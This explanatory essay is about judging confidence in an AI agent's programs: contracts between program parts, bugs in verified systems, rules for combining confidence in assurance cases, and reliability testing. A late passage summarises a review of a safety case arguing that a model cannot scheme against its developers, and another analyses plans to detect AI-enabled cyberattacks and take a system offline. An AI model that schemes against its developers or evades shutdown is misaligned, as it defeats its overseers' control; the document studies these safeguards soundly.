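A few of the test sets are very small. The SQL database task has 15 visible tests and 11 held-out ones, so each held-out test is worth 9 points. Four passes out of 11 would be 36%, so the reported 35% is probably an average over several runs. If the 11 tests were a random sample of possible queries, four passes would be compatible with a true pass rate from 11% to 69%. The improvement from 35 points to 9 amounts to about three tests. A single missing piece can also make many tests fail, so a large gap doesn't imply many faults.

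The general finding doesn't depend on that task, since the benchmark has 2,783 held-out tests. But the models are no longer the newest, and current ones would probably do better because stronger models had smaller gaps. Zhao and colleagues add that a small gap wouldn't prove a program correct, because the held-out tests cover only a sample of its possible uses.

### When local checks are enough

Correct parts make a correct whole if someone has also proved that they fit together. The usual method is assume-guarantee reasoning, in which each part has a contract that specifies what it assumes about its surroundings and what it guarantees if those assumptions hold.

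Suppose one part of the company's program, Total, adds up an order, and another, Invoice, calls Total and prints the amount due. Their contracts might be:

| Part | Assumes | Guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Total | Every quantity it receives is at least 1, and every price is in cents | It returns the correct total in cents |
| Invoice | The total it receives is correct and in cents | It sends Total only orders with quantities of at least 1 and prices in cents, and it prints the correct amount in dollars |

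The proof has three stages:

1. Prove that Total returns the correct total for every order that meets its assumptions.
2. Prove that Invoice keeps its guarantees, using only the contract for Total and never its code.
3. Prove that each part's assumptions follow from the other's guarantees.

If all three stages succeed, the two parts print the correct amount for every order, even if nobody has run them together. In the $450 bill example, the first two stages would succeed and the third would fail, because one part guarantees prices in cents and the other assumes they are in dollars. The company's 40 tests resemble the first two stages, but they check a few examples instead of proving every case. Nothing in the owner's report corresponds to the third stage.

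The argument isn't circular, even though each part relies on the other, because the guarantees take effect in sequence. Invoice sends its first order before it has used any answer from Total. That order is valid, so Total returns a correct answer. Invoice can rely on that answer when it continues, so neither part can be the first to break its contract.

The same reasoning can fail when the guarantee is that something will eventually happen. If two programs are each guaranteed to send a file after receiving the other's, both guarantees can hold forever without either program sending anything.

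To deal with shared state, a contract must also specify what the part leaves unchanged. *VERDICT* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a function that swaps two entries in a list. Its contract guarantees that the two entries change places and that nothing else changes. Without the second guarantee, a function that reverses the whole list by repeated swaps could not rely on the entries it had already moved staying in place.

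Many of these proofs use Hoare logic, whose basic statement {*P*} *f* {*Q*} means that if *P* is true before the part *f* runs, *Q* is true afterward. *FM-Agent* (2026) explains that once every function has a specification, developers can reason about each one separately and combine the proofs into a proof of the whole system. They need to check only the connections that exist, not all 780 pairs. Developers can also reuse a proof in another program, but *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) points out that the third stage depends on the particular combination, so they must repeat it for each new one.

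The combined proof covers only what the contracts state. In *AxDafny*, Breen, Letson and colleagues (2026) had an agent solve programming contest problems in Dafny, a language with a built-in proof checker. The contracts specified the right answers but generally set no limits on time or memory. The agent produced proved solutions to 75 of the 100 easy problems. When the researchers ran these under the contest's limits, 32 passed, 39 took too long and four used too much memory. Six of the 52 proved solutions to medium problems passed.

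None of the failures was a wrong answer. The slowness came partly from the automatic translation of Dafny programs into Python, and partly from the agent's choice of methods that were easy to prove correct but slow to run.

### Where proved systems still fail

In real systems, proofs of this kind eventually depend on parts that nobody has proved correct, such as the network or the operating system. For *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) spent more than eight months looking for errors in three systems with machine-checked proofs. All three systems use a protocol to keep copies of data consistent across several servers. The researchers found 16 bugs, none of them in the protocols.

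| Location | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Code connecting the proved part to the network and disk | 11 | A server assumed that one read from the network would return a whole request, and crashed when it got only part |
| Tools that run the proof | 3 | With an incompatible library installed, the tool could accept incorrect programs |
| Specification | 2 | After the researchers turned off the protection against duplicate requests, the proof still succeeded |

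Many of these are failures of the third stage. The proved code relied on a property of the network or the disk that other code was supposed to provide but didn't. For example, one system's protocol assumed that messages between servers would arrive reliably, but the servers sent them by a method that can lose or duplicate them. A lost message could leave a server with old data indefinitely.

One of the 11 bugs was in code that the system had generated from the proved part. When a server fell more than 500,000 requests behind, that code used up its working memory and crashed. The proof had established that the code's answers were right, but it didn't cover whether the code would have enough memory to calculate them.

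The three systems were research prototypes, and finding no protocol bugs doesn't prove there were none. But Fonseca and colleagues found many protocol bugs among the known bugs in mature systems without proofs, so the proofs do seem to have removed a common kind of error. The proofs also made testing easier, because the remaining bugs were mostly in a few hundred lines where proved and unproved code meet. A set of tests aimed at those places could detect 13 of the 16 bugs.

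Later cases are similar. In *Verification Theatre*, Kobeissi (2026) reports 13 vulnerabilities in two cryptographic libraries advertised as formally verified. Nine were in code without proofs, and one of those nine caused decryption failures in the messaging app Signal.

In another case, a tester ran lean-zip, a file compression program with machine-checked proofs, 105 million times. According to figures quoted by the blog jmason.ie (2026), the program's own code had no memory errors, and both bugs found were outside what the proofs covered. The blog kirancodes.me reports that one was in the code that opens archives, which has no proofs. That code read a size from the file and reserved that much memory without checking whether the size was reasonable. The other was in the runtime, the software that every program in the same language relies on.

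### Can models write the contracts?

Contracts take skill and time to write, so the method is of little use to the owner unless the agent can write them. Early results were poor. In *Local Success Does Not Compose*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) removed the contracts from 400 Dafny programs, each with two to five functions that use one another's results, and had models write new ones that would let Dafny prove the program correct. On the 300 programs whose functions form a chain, the best model succeeded on 2% within eight attempts. On earlier benchmarks of single functions, models had succeeded more than 58% of the time.

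Multiplication alone doesn't explain the difference. The chains average 3.2 functions, so a 58% chance of passing each function would give about a 17% chance of passing a whole chain. The comparison is rough because the earlier benchmarks used different tasks.

In an example from the paper's first version (2025), a small omission broke a proof. One function correctly added up the digits of a number, but the model's contract didn't state that the result is never negative. The next function required a non-negative input, so Dafny couldn't complete the proof. This failure is safer than the owner's because the checker rejected a correct program instead of accepting a wrong one.

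That first version tested 13 models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and attributed their failures to a basic limit of how language models work. Later results make this doubtful. In *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations Using LLMs* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 together produced working annotations for 98.2% of 110 moderately complex Dafny programs, also within eight attempts. The models could repair their work after a failed proof.

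*VERDICT*, the system from the list-swapping example, applies the same kind of feedback to contracts between functions. It gives each function in a C program its own Claude agent, which writes that function's contract. The agents all start at once and guess the contracts of the functions they depend on. When a guess is wrong, the agents have to resolve the conflict, which can take three forms.

In the company's program, the contract for Total might guarantee too little, for instance only that Total returns a number. It might instead assume too much, such as that every order has at least two items, so that Invoice couldn't use Total for a single item. Or Invoice's contract might assume too little about the orders it receives to show that they are valid for Total. In the first two cases, the agent for Invoice asks the agent for Total to change its contract. In the third, the agent for Invoice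 adds an assumption to its own contract, and every part that calls Invoice must then satisfy it.

With Claude Opus 4.5, the system proved 99.9% of the statements needed to rule out runtime errors in 15 programs. The largest had 210 functions and over 20,000 lines, and the work took a few hours. The requests between agents mattered most where functions call each other in long chains. In two such programs, the share of the agents' own annotations that could be proved fell from 99.7% to 81% when the researchers disabled the requests.

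A runtime error is a fault such as dividing by zero or reading memory that doesn't belong to the program. The largest program reads the certificates that identify websites, and a version that wrongly rejected every certificate could still have no runtime errors. About 9% of the agents' annotations for that program remained unproved, and any proof that relies on one of them holds only if that annotation is true.

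Contracts are harder to write for steps that produce text. A function can guarantee that its result is never negative, but it is hard to state precisely what a summary of customer complaints guarantees to the step that uses it. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) lists contracts between language-model agents as an open problem, because the same agent can produce different outputs from the same input.

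Contracts can help even without proofs. In *OSFoundry*, agents wrote an operating system from about 8,000 lines of specification that recorded what each module relies on and what it provides to others. The system started and passed all 70 of its functional tests. On 11 repairs to Linux, a small sample, the same approach was 1.8 times as accurate as Codex with GPT-5.5. Zhang and colleagues also gave their agents a separate reviewer and a store of expert knowledge, so the contracts may explain only part of these results.

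The owner could ask the company's agent for a similar list of what each step requires and produces, including units, formats and order. The program can then check many of these assumptions while it runs. If step 9 had stored the price as "450 cents" instead of 450, the invoice code could have converted it or stopped before printing the bill.

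## Rules for combining confidence in the parts

The owner's overall claim depends on the claims that each step is right, that the checks examined everything that matters, and that the parts fit together. Each has its own evidence and doubts, so the owner needs a way to combine confidence in them. Engineers who have to justify a dangerous system, such as a nuclear plant, face the same problem. They write an assurance case, a structured argument in which evidence supports subclaims and the subclaims support a top claim about the whole system.

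An assurance case about safety is usually called a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) dates the formal introduction of safety cases to 1965, in the British nuclear industry. Carmakers and hospitals have since adopted them, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind include them in their safety frameworks.

The top claim about the wholesale company's program is that it correctly answers every query its specification allows. One subclaim is that all 40 steps are right, and the evidence for it is the test log. Bloomfield and Rushby distinguish a measured claim, which states what the evidence is ("all 40 tests passed"), from a useful claim, which states what the evidence means ("all 40 steps are right"). People easily confuse the two when they read such a log. The owner can confirm the measured claim by reading the log, so nearly all the doubt is about whether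 the useful claim follows from it.

Feakins and colleagues find a similar gap in some safety cases for AI. One cites evidence for the claim that a system poses no risk of new kinds of cyberattack, but gives no argument connecting the evidence to the claim. They also criticize AI developers for writing safety cases mainly at the end of development, after tests have failed to find a problem. They argue that aircraft are safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout their design, and that the absence of crashes in testing is only one part of the argument for their safety.

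### Seven rules and one example

In December 2025, Bloomfield and Rushby published a method that starts from the evidence and works upward, calculating confidence in each claim from confidence in the claims below it. The calculation depends on how the subclaims support the claim above them. Their example has three subclaims, with confidence of 0.9, 0.85 and 0.8:

| Rule | Calculation | Result | What the result measures |
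|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of doubts | 1 − (0.1 + 0.15 + 0.2) | 0.55 | Lowest possible chance that all three claims are true |
| Product | 0.9 × 0.85 × 0.8 | 0.612 | Chance that all three are true, if they are independent |
| Conditional chain | 0.9 × 0.89 × 0.95 | 0.761 | Chance that all three are true, given how they depend on each other |
| Average | (0.9 + 0.85 + 0.8) / 3 | 0.85 | Chance that a random case goes well, with three equally common kinds of case |
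| Weighted average | 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.85 + 0.2 × 0.8 | 0.865 | The same, with kinds that make up 50%, 30% and 20% of cases |
| Containment | largest of the three | 0.9 | Lowest possible chance that at least one of three arguments for the same claim is good |
| Diversity | 1 − 0.1 × 0.15 × 0.2 | 0.997 | The same chance, if the arguments fail independently |

(Bloomfield and Rushby's printed formula for the weighted average swaps the last two confidences, which would give 0.86.)

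The results run from 0.55 to 0.997 mainly because the rules calculate different things. The sum of doubts, the product and the conditional chain all apply when every subclaim must be true. The sum of doubts is the lower Fréchet bound. The conditional chain is the chain rule, and the product is the same rule without its conditions. In the example, the second claim has an 89% chance of being true if the first is, and the third has a 95% chance if both of the others are. These figures are higher than the 85% and 80% the two claims have without those conditions, so the claims tend to be true together, and the conditional chain gives a higher result than the product.

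Containment and diversity apply to several arguments for a single claim. Bloomfield and Rushby picture every way in which the claim could be false as a point inside a rectangle. Each argument rules out some area of the rectangle, and its confidence is the share that it rules out. Two arguments with confidence *a* and *b* together rule out

*a* + *b* − overlap

If two arguments with confidence *a* and *b* are independent, the overlap between the possibilities they rule out is *a* × *b*, and the remaining doubt is (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*), which is the diversity rule. If one argument rules out only possibilities that the other also rules out, it adds nothing and the combined confidence is the larger of *a* and *b*, which is the containment rule. The difference can be large when the arguments are weak. Two arguments with 49% confidence each give a combined confidence of 74% if they are independent,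 49% if they rule out the same possibilities, and 98% if the possibilities they rule out don't overlap.

Weighted averages apply when every case belongs to exactly one kind. Each kind's share of the cases is multiplied by its chance of going well, and the sum of these products is the chance that a random case goes well.

### Choosing a rule for an agent's run

When steps build on one another, the probability that all of them are correct is the product of each step's probability of being correct given that the earlier steps are correct. Someone who reviews step 17 usually takes the earlier steps as given, so their estimate is already this conditional probability. If nobody knows how errors in different steps are related, adding the steps' error probabilities gives a safe upper limit on the chance that at least one step is wrong.

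Averaging confidence across an agent's steps would be a serious mistake. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest averaging for arguments over the components of a larger system, among other uses. If confidence in each of 40 passed steps is 98.9%, the average is also 98.9%, as it would be for 4,000 steps. But the chance that all 40 are right is only 65% if errors are independent.

In earlier work, Bloomfield and Rushby recommended multiplying the confidences in the subclaims or adding up the doubts, but they no longer recommend either rule for general use. They object that both rules always produce very low confidence in the top claim of a large argument and take little account of its structure. That may be a good objection when the subclaims support each other. But if a single wrong step makes the top claim false, confidence in a long chain should be low.

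The diversity rule applies to several checks of the same claim, provided that their misses are independent. If all the checks can inherit one misreading, the ceiling from common causes applies instead. The result also depends on which measure of confidence is used as input. Bloomfield and Rushby measure confidence as the probability of the claim given the evidence, and this probability also reflects what the assessor believed beforehand. In one of their examples, an assessor is 95% confident from testing that a program contains no unreachable code (code that normal operation never runs), and 90% confident from static analysis, which examines the code without running it. The doubts of 5% and 10% multiply to 0.5%, so the combined confidence is 99.5%.

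Whether that is right depends on how likely the claim was before either piece of evidence. The two confidences correspond to odds of 19 to 1 and 9 to 1. If the claim began at 50%, these odds come entirely from the evidence, and two independent pieces give 19 × 9 = 171 to 1, or 99.4%, so the diversity rule is almost exact. But if the claim was already 80% likely, both figures include the same starting odds of 4 to 1. Counting them only once gives 171 / 4, or about 43 to 1, which is 97.7%. If the claim was already 90% likely, the static analysis added nothing, and the combined confidence is just the 95% from testing.

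This double-counts the agent's record, as in the example of the misread specification. If a step is 95% likely to be right before any test, two worthless checks would seem to raise confidence in the step to 99.75%.

The weighted average suits different kinds of use. It gave the earlier figure of 90% confidence for the analyst's next query, when there was only 60% confidence that the whole program was right.

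### What an average over hazards means

Bloomfield and Rushby illustrate the weighted average with a system that faces two hazards. They attribute 60% of the risk to hazard 1 alone, 30% to hazard 2 alone and 10% to everything else, including both hazards at once. Confidence that the system deals with these is 90%, 95% and 80%, so the average is

0.6 × 90% + 0.3 × 95% + 0.1 × 80% = 90.5%

If the weights are the shares of emergencies of each kind, 90.5% is the chance that the system handles a random emergency. The chance that it can handle all three kinds is lower. However the three claims are related, that chance is at most 80%, the confidence in the weakest claim, and at least 65%, since the doubts of 10%, 5% and 20% add up to 35%. If the claims are independent, it is 68.4%.

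The average is valid only if the three parts don't overlap. Emergencies don't overlap because each is of a single kind, but design faults can, since the same system can mishandle both hazard 1 and hazard 2. A passenger who will face at most one emergency might reasonably care about the average, but a regulator deciding whether the design handles every known hazard needs the lower figure.

### The claim that the parts are enough

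The top claim may be false even if every subclaim is true. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore attach a sideclaim to a step in the argument. The sideclaim states when the subclaims are enough to establish the claim above them. In the hazard example, the sideclaim is that the three kinds of emergency don't overlap and together cover every case. With 99% confidence in the sideclaim, the total confidence becomes 90.5% × 99% = 89.6%.

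A false sideclaim can also make good evidence irrelevant. Engineers sometimes use test coverage to show that an aircraft program contains no unreachable code. The sideclaim is that they measured coverage on the compiled program that will run. If they measured it on the source code instead, confidence in the sideclaim is zero, and this part of the argument supports nothing, however carefully they ran the tests.

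Because the rule multiplies by confidence in the sideclaim, the result can't be higher than that confidence. For the company's program, a suitable sideclaim is that if all 40 steps are right, the program correctly answers every permitted query. This would be false if the parts didn't fit together or if the program needed something that none of the 40 steps provides. If the owner were 80% confident in this sideclaim, the argument could support at most 80% confidence in the program, even with proof that every step was right. Another thousand tests of single steps wouldn't change that limit, but evidence about how the finished program behaves could.

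Multiplying by the confidence in a sideclaim sometimes gives too low a result. In the example with testing and static analysis, Bloomfield and Rushby assume 90% confidence in the sideclaim that the two methods are diverse enough. Multiplying this by 99.5% gives about 89.5%, which is less than the 95% from testing alone, even though a second piece of favorable evidence shouldn't lower confidence.

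The full formula shows where the problem lies:

P(claim) = P(claim | sideclaim true) × P(sideclaim true) + P(claim | sideclaim false) × P(sideclaim false)

Multiplication keeps only the first term, 0.9 × 99.5%, which is right only if the claim is certainly false whenever the sideclaim is false. But even if the two methods overlapped completely, testing would still justify 95% confidence, so the total is 0.9 × 99.5% + 0.1 × 95%, or about 99%. Multiplication is right for the company's program, where the second term is zero because a program whose parts don't fit together gives wrong answers to some queries.

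### Taking an AI system offline

Some claims have to hold in sequence. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett and colleagues examine an argument that a company could respond within seven days if its AI system made a new kind of cyberattack possible. It has three subclaims:

| Subclaim | Time allowed | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring detects the new attack | 1 day | 48% |
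| The company updates its safety case after the attack is detected | 5 days | 81% |
| The company takes the system offline once its top safety claim is false | 1 day | 56% |

All three must succeed, so the chance of success is 0.48 × 0.81 × 0.56, or 22%. An average would give 62%, which is far too high because a quick update is useless if nobody has noticed the attack. Subtracting the doubts from 100% leaves no confidence at all, because they total 115%.

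Bloomfield and Rushby later reanalyzed this example. The product normally requires independence, but they consider it exact here because each subclaim is conditional on the earlier stages succeeding. The 81%, for example, is the chance of a timely update once someone has detected the attack.

The inputs are hypothetical, and each of the three confidences is a product. The 48% for detection is 60% confidence in the claim given its evidence, multiplied by 80% confidence in a sideclaim. When Barrett and colleagues also include an 80% sideclaim for the argument as a whole, the result falls from 22% to 17%.

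That makes seven inputs. To be 95% confident that the response would succeed, the company would need about 99.3% confidence in each, whether it multiplied the confidences or added the doubts. Barrett and colleagues consider this extremely hard to achieve, because some inputs are forecasts of what people will do, such as how likely executives are to shut down a system despite the cost.

They also worry that a more thorough argument will look weaker, since every additional claim with any doubt lowers the product. This shouldn't happen when someone only divides a claim into smaller ones. If confidence in a claim is 90%, and it splits into two equally doubtful and independent parts, confidence in each part should be about 95%, and the product is still 90%. Adding a requirement that the argument had overlooked lowers the figure, but only because leaving it out was equivalent to assigning it 100%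 confidence.

Even with invented inputs, the calculation can help a company decide which doubt to investigate first. One doubt concerns detection, because attackers have sometimes exploited software flaws for weeks before anyone noticed. If resolving it raised confidence in the evidence for detection from 60% to 85%, the total would rise from 17% to 25%. If resolving the doubt about whether executives would follow the shutdown procedure raised another input from 80% to 90%, the total would rise only to 20%. The comparison depends on the assumed improvements, but it does not require believing that the plan's true chance of success is 17%.

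### A weak oracle in a Bayesian network

When claims depend on each other in more complicated ways, Bloomfield and Rushby recommend a Bayesian network. This is a diagram with an arrow from each uncertain fact to the facts it influences, and a table of conditional probabilities for each fact. Software uses the tables to calculate how evidence about one fact changes the probabilities of the others.

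Their example is a program that has passed its tests. Its developers used the same specification to write the program and to build the test oracle. The specification has a 99% chance of being right. If it is right, the program also has a 99% chance of being right, and the oracle is nearly always good. If the specification is wrong, the program is right only half the time and the oracle is nearly always bad.

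In this model, a right program passes its tests 98.5% of the time, but a wrong one also passes 33% of the time. The high false-pass rate comes from the shared specification. The model's inputs imply that the oracle is bad in only 3% of cases when the program is right, but in about 35% when the program is wrong. A good oracle passes a wrong program 5% of the time, and the reported result requires a bad oracle to pass one about 86% of the time:

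P(pass | wrong program) = 0.65 × 5% + 0.35 × 86% = 33%

An assessor who assumed that the oracle's quality was independent of the program's quality would get about 8% instead. That would make the tests look about four times as good at stopping wrong programs as they are.

Because wrong programs pass so often, a pass has a likelihood ratio of only about 3. It raises confidence that the program is right from 98.5% to 99.5%. Most of that confidence existed before the tests, as it did for the agent that gets 95% of its steps right.

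Bloomfield and Rushby then also require developers to confirm, before testing, that the specification is clear enough to test against. This makes a bad oracle less likely, so the share of wrong programs that pass falls from 33% to 13% with the same number of tests. Confidence after a pass rises to 99.85%.

For comparison, they also apply the averaging rule to the same argument. With 99% confidence in the specification, 97% in the test results and 92% in the oracle, the average is 96%. This average does not account for the connection between the oracle and the specification. It is also too high, because the probability that all three claims are true cannot exceed 92%, the confidence in the least certain claim.

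A network needs more inputs than the simpler rules do, and a mistake in one of them is easy to miss. Bloomfield and Rushby's printed table gives 30%, rather than 86%, as the chance that a bad oracle passes a wrong program. With 30%, only about 14% of wrong programs would pass, and confidence after a pass would be 99.8% instead of 99.5%. Few readers would find either confidence figure suspicious. Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge making up the inputs and say that the relationships in the model matter more than the exact values.

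### The case against calculating confidence

Graydon and Holloway (2016), in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, doubt that such figures are a safe basis for approving a critical system. Their review for NASA covered 12 methods. Most of the papers that proposed them offered a single example with a plausible result, which doesn't show that a method will work elsewhere. One team ran an experiment with 31 Master's students, but used the same data to set up the method and to test it. Another surveyed 21 safety experts, and 13 agreed that its method would lead to more accurate assessments, but the experts had no data on its accuracy.

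Graydon and Holloway then changed the papers' own examples to see whether the methods still gave sensible answers. They found implausible results for nine of the 12. The other three had no worked example that they could reproduce or adapt.

One of Graydon and Holloway's counterexamples uses a method by Ayoub and colleagues that scores each claim by how well the evidence supports it. The system in the example has 21 hazards. With good evidence for every hazard, the claim that the system deals with all of them scores 0.801. They then replaced the evidence for one hazard with very poor evidence, cutting its score from 0.8 to 0.05. The overall score fell only to 0.765, and the method still rated the argument acceptable. The good evidence for the other hazards hid that one was probably out of control.

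Describing 19 of the well-supported hazards as a single hazard lowered the overall score from 0.765 to 0.079, although neither the system nor the evidence had changed. An engineer could therefore make an unacceptable argument acceptable just by dividing the hazards more finely.

Bloomfield and Rushby reply that this can't happen in Assurance 2.0, their framework for assurance cases. Assessors must decide that every claim is true and every step of the argument is logically sound before they calculate confidence. They would therefore reject a hazard claim with very poor evidence before calculating any average that could hide it.

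Their sideclaims also deal well with another counterexample. In a method by Zhao, Zhang, Lu and Zeng, confidence that a system is safe depends partly on confidence that the list of hazards is complete. Graydon and Holloway changed this second figure from the original 85% to 99.9%, and then to 0.1%:

| Confidence that the hazard list is complete | Confidence in safety, original method | Confidence in safety, with a sideclaim |
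|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 90.0% | 89.9% |
| 85% | 89.5% | 76.5% |
| 0.1% | 86.4% | 0.09% |

The original method gives 86% confidence in the safety of a system whose hazard list is almost certainly incomplete. Multiplying by the confidence in the sideclaim gives a much more sensible result. Bloomfield and Rushby would reject the argument in the last row before calculating anything.

The reply works less well for subclaims that are doubtful but not obviously false. The paper's own hazard example includes a claim with 80% confidence, so such claims evidently pass the first stage. Suppose a system has 20 hazards, with 99% confidence that it handles each of 19 and 80% confidence for the last. All 20 claims might pass the review, and their plain average would be 98%, but the chance that the system handles every hazard is at most 80%.

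The plain average also depends on how the hazards are divided. If the 19 were merged into one hazard with 99% confidence, the average would fall to 89.5%. Bloomfield and Rushby consider such examples contrived, because arguments usually divide in a natural way and confidence in the parts would change with the division. Weighting each hazard by how often it occurs is better, because splitting a hazard also splits its weight and leaves the average unchanged. But this requires knowing how often each hazard occurs, and the result still isn't the chance that the system handles all of them.

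Assessors can also disagree about which rule to use. Suppose two assessors agree on confidence of 0.9, 0.85 and 0.8. One could report 0.612 because they think all three claims must be true, while the other could report 0.997 because they see three independent arguments for the same claim. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest trying several assumptions to see how much they matter. They don't report an experiment on whether assessors choose the same rule.

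Graydon and Holloway propose three tests for any method of this kind. Different people who apply it to the same argument should get similar results. Different but acceptable arguments about the same system should also give similar results. And systems with higher calculated confidence should have fewer accidents. They add that the first test isn't enough, because a method that always reported "medium confidence" would pass it.

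Words are not necessarily safer than numbers for expressing confidence. Bloomfield and Rushby recall that before the Bay of Pigs invasion, US officials interpreted a "fair chance" of success in different ways. Using a number can reveal that kind of disagreement, but it can also make a guess look like a measurement. They also describe how, before the *Challenger* disaster, managers relied on numerical estimates that understated the risk, while engineers had serious concerns about seals in cold weather.

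### Where the inputs come from

Every rule needs confidence figures for the claims at the bottom of the argument. Graydon and Holloway found no trustworthy source for these figures, and Bloomfield and Rushby leave most of them to the judgment of assessors and experts.

Barrett and colleagues used language models as the experts in the Delphi method, in which experts give estimates, see a summary of the group's answers and then revise their own. The panel was 50 copies of GPT-4o-mini, a small and now old model, in 40 roles such as economist and policy analyst. On 100 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, the panel's probabilities matched how often the events happened more closely than the site's own forecasts did.

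The panel then assessed doubts about the cyberattack argument. For example, it gave a 71% probability that cyber risks would develop faster than the company could monitor them. Ten repetitions of the procedure varied by only about six percentage points, which shows that the procedure is repeatable but not that 71% is right. The panel consists of fifty copies of one model, so they are likely to share errors.

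*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) assesses Google DeepMind's argument that a model lacks the abilities it would need to scheme against its developers. The reviewers asked whether each piece of evidence was more likely if the claim was true than if it was false, which is the idea behind a likelihood ratio. They answered on a five-category scale from "strong confirmation" to "disconfirmation" rather than with precise figures. They judged that the tests moderately confirmed the narrow claim that current models don't reliably show the particular situationally aware behaviors measured, but only weakly confirmed the stronger claim that the models lack the situational awareness that would matter in real use.

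A later example in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) gives no overall confidence figure because the safety case was still too immature. *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments* (2026) takes another approach, giving each claim separate values for belief, disbelief and uncertainty. Someone still has to supply these values, but they distinguish an assessor with no evidence from one with strong evidence on both sides, even though both might say "50%".

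Supplying the inputs these rules need can take a lot of work. Diemert and Weber (2026), in *A Scalability Analysis of Quantitative Confidence Assessment Methods for Assurance Cases*, found that six published cases averaged 370 elements (claims, pieces of evidence and recorded doubts). They estimate that applying a Bayesian network method to a case of about that size would take 480 decisions and 14 hours, even with software that fills in common settings. About 11 of those hours go to judging the evidence, at an assumed five minutes per item. Five minutes is enough to confirm that someone approved a document, but finding out how often a test passes wrong code takes far longer, because someone might have to plant dozens of errors and run the test on each.

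An agent can do similar jobs many times, so the owner of the company's program can measure some inputs that someone assessing a new nuclear plant would have to ask an expert to guess. A sample of the agent's past steps would show how often it gets them right, and planted errors would show how often its tests miss mistakes. The sideclaim is that right steps make a right program, and finding out how often that holds requires testing finished programs.

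## Testing the finished result and computing an overall figure

An end-to-end trial runs the finished program on a real request and compares its final answer with the right one. The wholesale company, for example, could run a query from last year's work and compare the result with the accountant's figures. If a step the query uses is wrong, or two parts don't fit together, the answer will often be wrong. The owner doesn't need to know how reliable each step is or how errors in different steps are related, because the trial runs all the parts together.

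Trials still depend on having expected answers from a source that doesn't share the agent's misreadings, and requests that resemble those people will make. A trial that compares sales totals also can't reveal that a stranger could read the customer records.

### The rule of three

Suppose that the program passes *n* trials without a failure. If each use fails with probability *q*, and the trials are independent, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − *q*)ⁿ. The usual 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which a clean record would have had only a 5% chance:

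(1 − *q*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *q*) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. For small *q*, ln(1 − *q*) is close to −*q*, so *q* is about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

| Clean trials | Upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 20 | 15% (14% without the approximation) |
| 60 | 5% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

The 95% means that if the program failed in at least 5% of uses, it would pass 60 trials in a row less than one time in twenty. One failure in the 60 trials would raise the bound from 5% to about 8%.

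The bound applies to the rate of wrong answers, which is a weaker claim than the owner's. A program that gives a wrong answer 5% of the time has a 64% chance of giving at least one in its next 20 uses.

It also applies only to the kind of use that the trials represent. In the earlier example, the program gave wrong totals by region, which the analyst needs in a quarter of her queries and the clerk in one in 200. Twenty trials drawn from the analyst's work would expose that fault 99.7% of the time, compared with less than 10% for twenty from the clerk's. Trials can also be less independent than they look. Twenty queries about the same customer on the same day may all run the same few lines of code.

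### Why trials can't show very high reliability

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked what someone with no prior opinion of a program should expect after watching it run without failure for a time *t*₀. They found that the chance of it running for a further time *t* without failure is

*t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*)

After 1,000 hours without failure, the program therefore has a 50% chance of running another 1,000 hours without failure, and a 9% chance of running another 10,000. An observer would have to watch a billion hours of correct operation before expecting another billion.

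Some systems do have requirements of that order. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, consider a system that may fail at most once in a billion 10-hour missions. Its average time to failure is about 10 billion hours. Engineers running 10,000 copies at once would wait an average of 114 years for the first failure, and one failure is too few for a good estimate.

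Finding and fixing faults doesn't get around this. Littlewood and Strigini give data from testing a command and control system. After 40 failures and repairs, and 6,380 units of running time, the expected time to the next failure was 289 units. After 130 failures and 74,364 units, it was 1,054. Nearly twelve times as much testing improved reliability less than fourfold, because the faults that cause frequent failures show up first and later repairs remove faults that cause failures less often.

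The wholesale company's program doesn't have to meet an aircraft standard, and a query takes a fraction of a second. Butler and Finelli calculate that tests can show extreme reliability if a system rarely receives inputs and testers can run each test quickly. With one input a month and a tenth of a second per test, the expected testing time falls to 16 days. But they add that someone must determine whether each answer is right, which often takes much longer than running the program. If the accountant needs ten minutes to work out each expected answer, 60 trials take ten hours, and the 3,000 trials needed for a bound of 0.1% take 500 hours.

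### Trying one program or sampling many

Twenty trials of one program can't show how often the agent builds a correct program. A software supplier that uses the same agent for many customers could find out by sampling finished programs. If experts thoroughly examined 60 of them and found no faults, the rule of three would put the share of faulty programs below 5%. The supplier would then have reason to be confident in the next program before anyone had used it.

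Littlewood and Strigini also give a formula for this case. If a method's first *n* products all succeeded, and the observer began with no opinion of the method, the chance that the next one succeeds is (*n* + 1) / (*n* + 2). After 20 successes, that is about 95%. The formula assumes the next job is like the earlier ones, but they point out that nobody has a convincing measure of how similar two software projects are. A new model, different tools or a much larger job could make the agent's record a poor guide.

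Researchers can also sample an agent's or a model's work by task. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) defines a model's reliability as the chance that it completes the next *n* tasks, drawn from its operational profile, without failure. A supplier could estimate this chance from repeated runs, but the owner has a single program and can only try it in many uses.

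### Combining trials with a prior belief

The owner usually knows something before the trials begin, such as how often the agent's earlier programs were correct. Bayes' rule can combine that knowledge with the trial results, but it normally requires a complete prior distribution (a probability for every possible failure rate), which few people could justify.

*The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) explains that conservative Bayesian inference requires the assessor to state only the beliefs that the evidence justifies. The assessor then calculates which of all the prior distributions that fit those beliefs gives the claim the least support.

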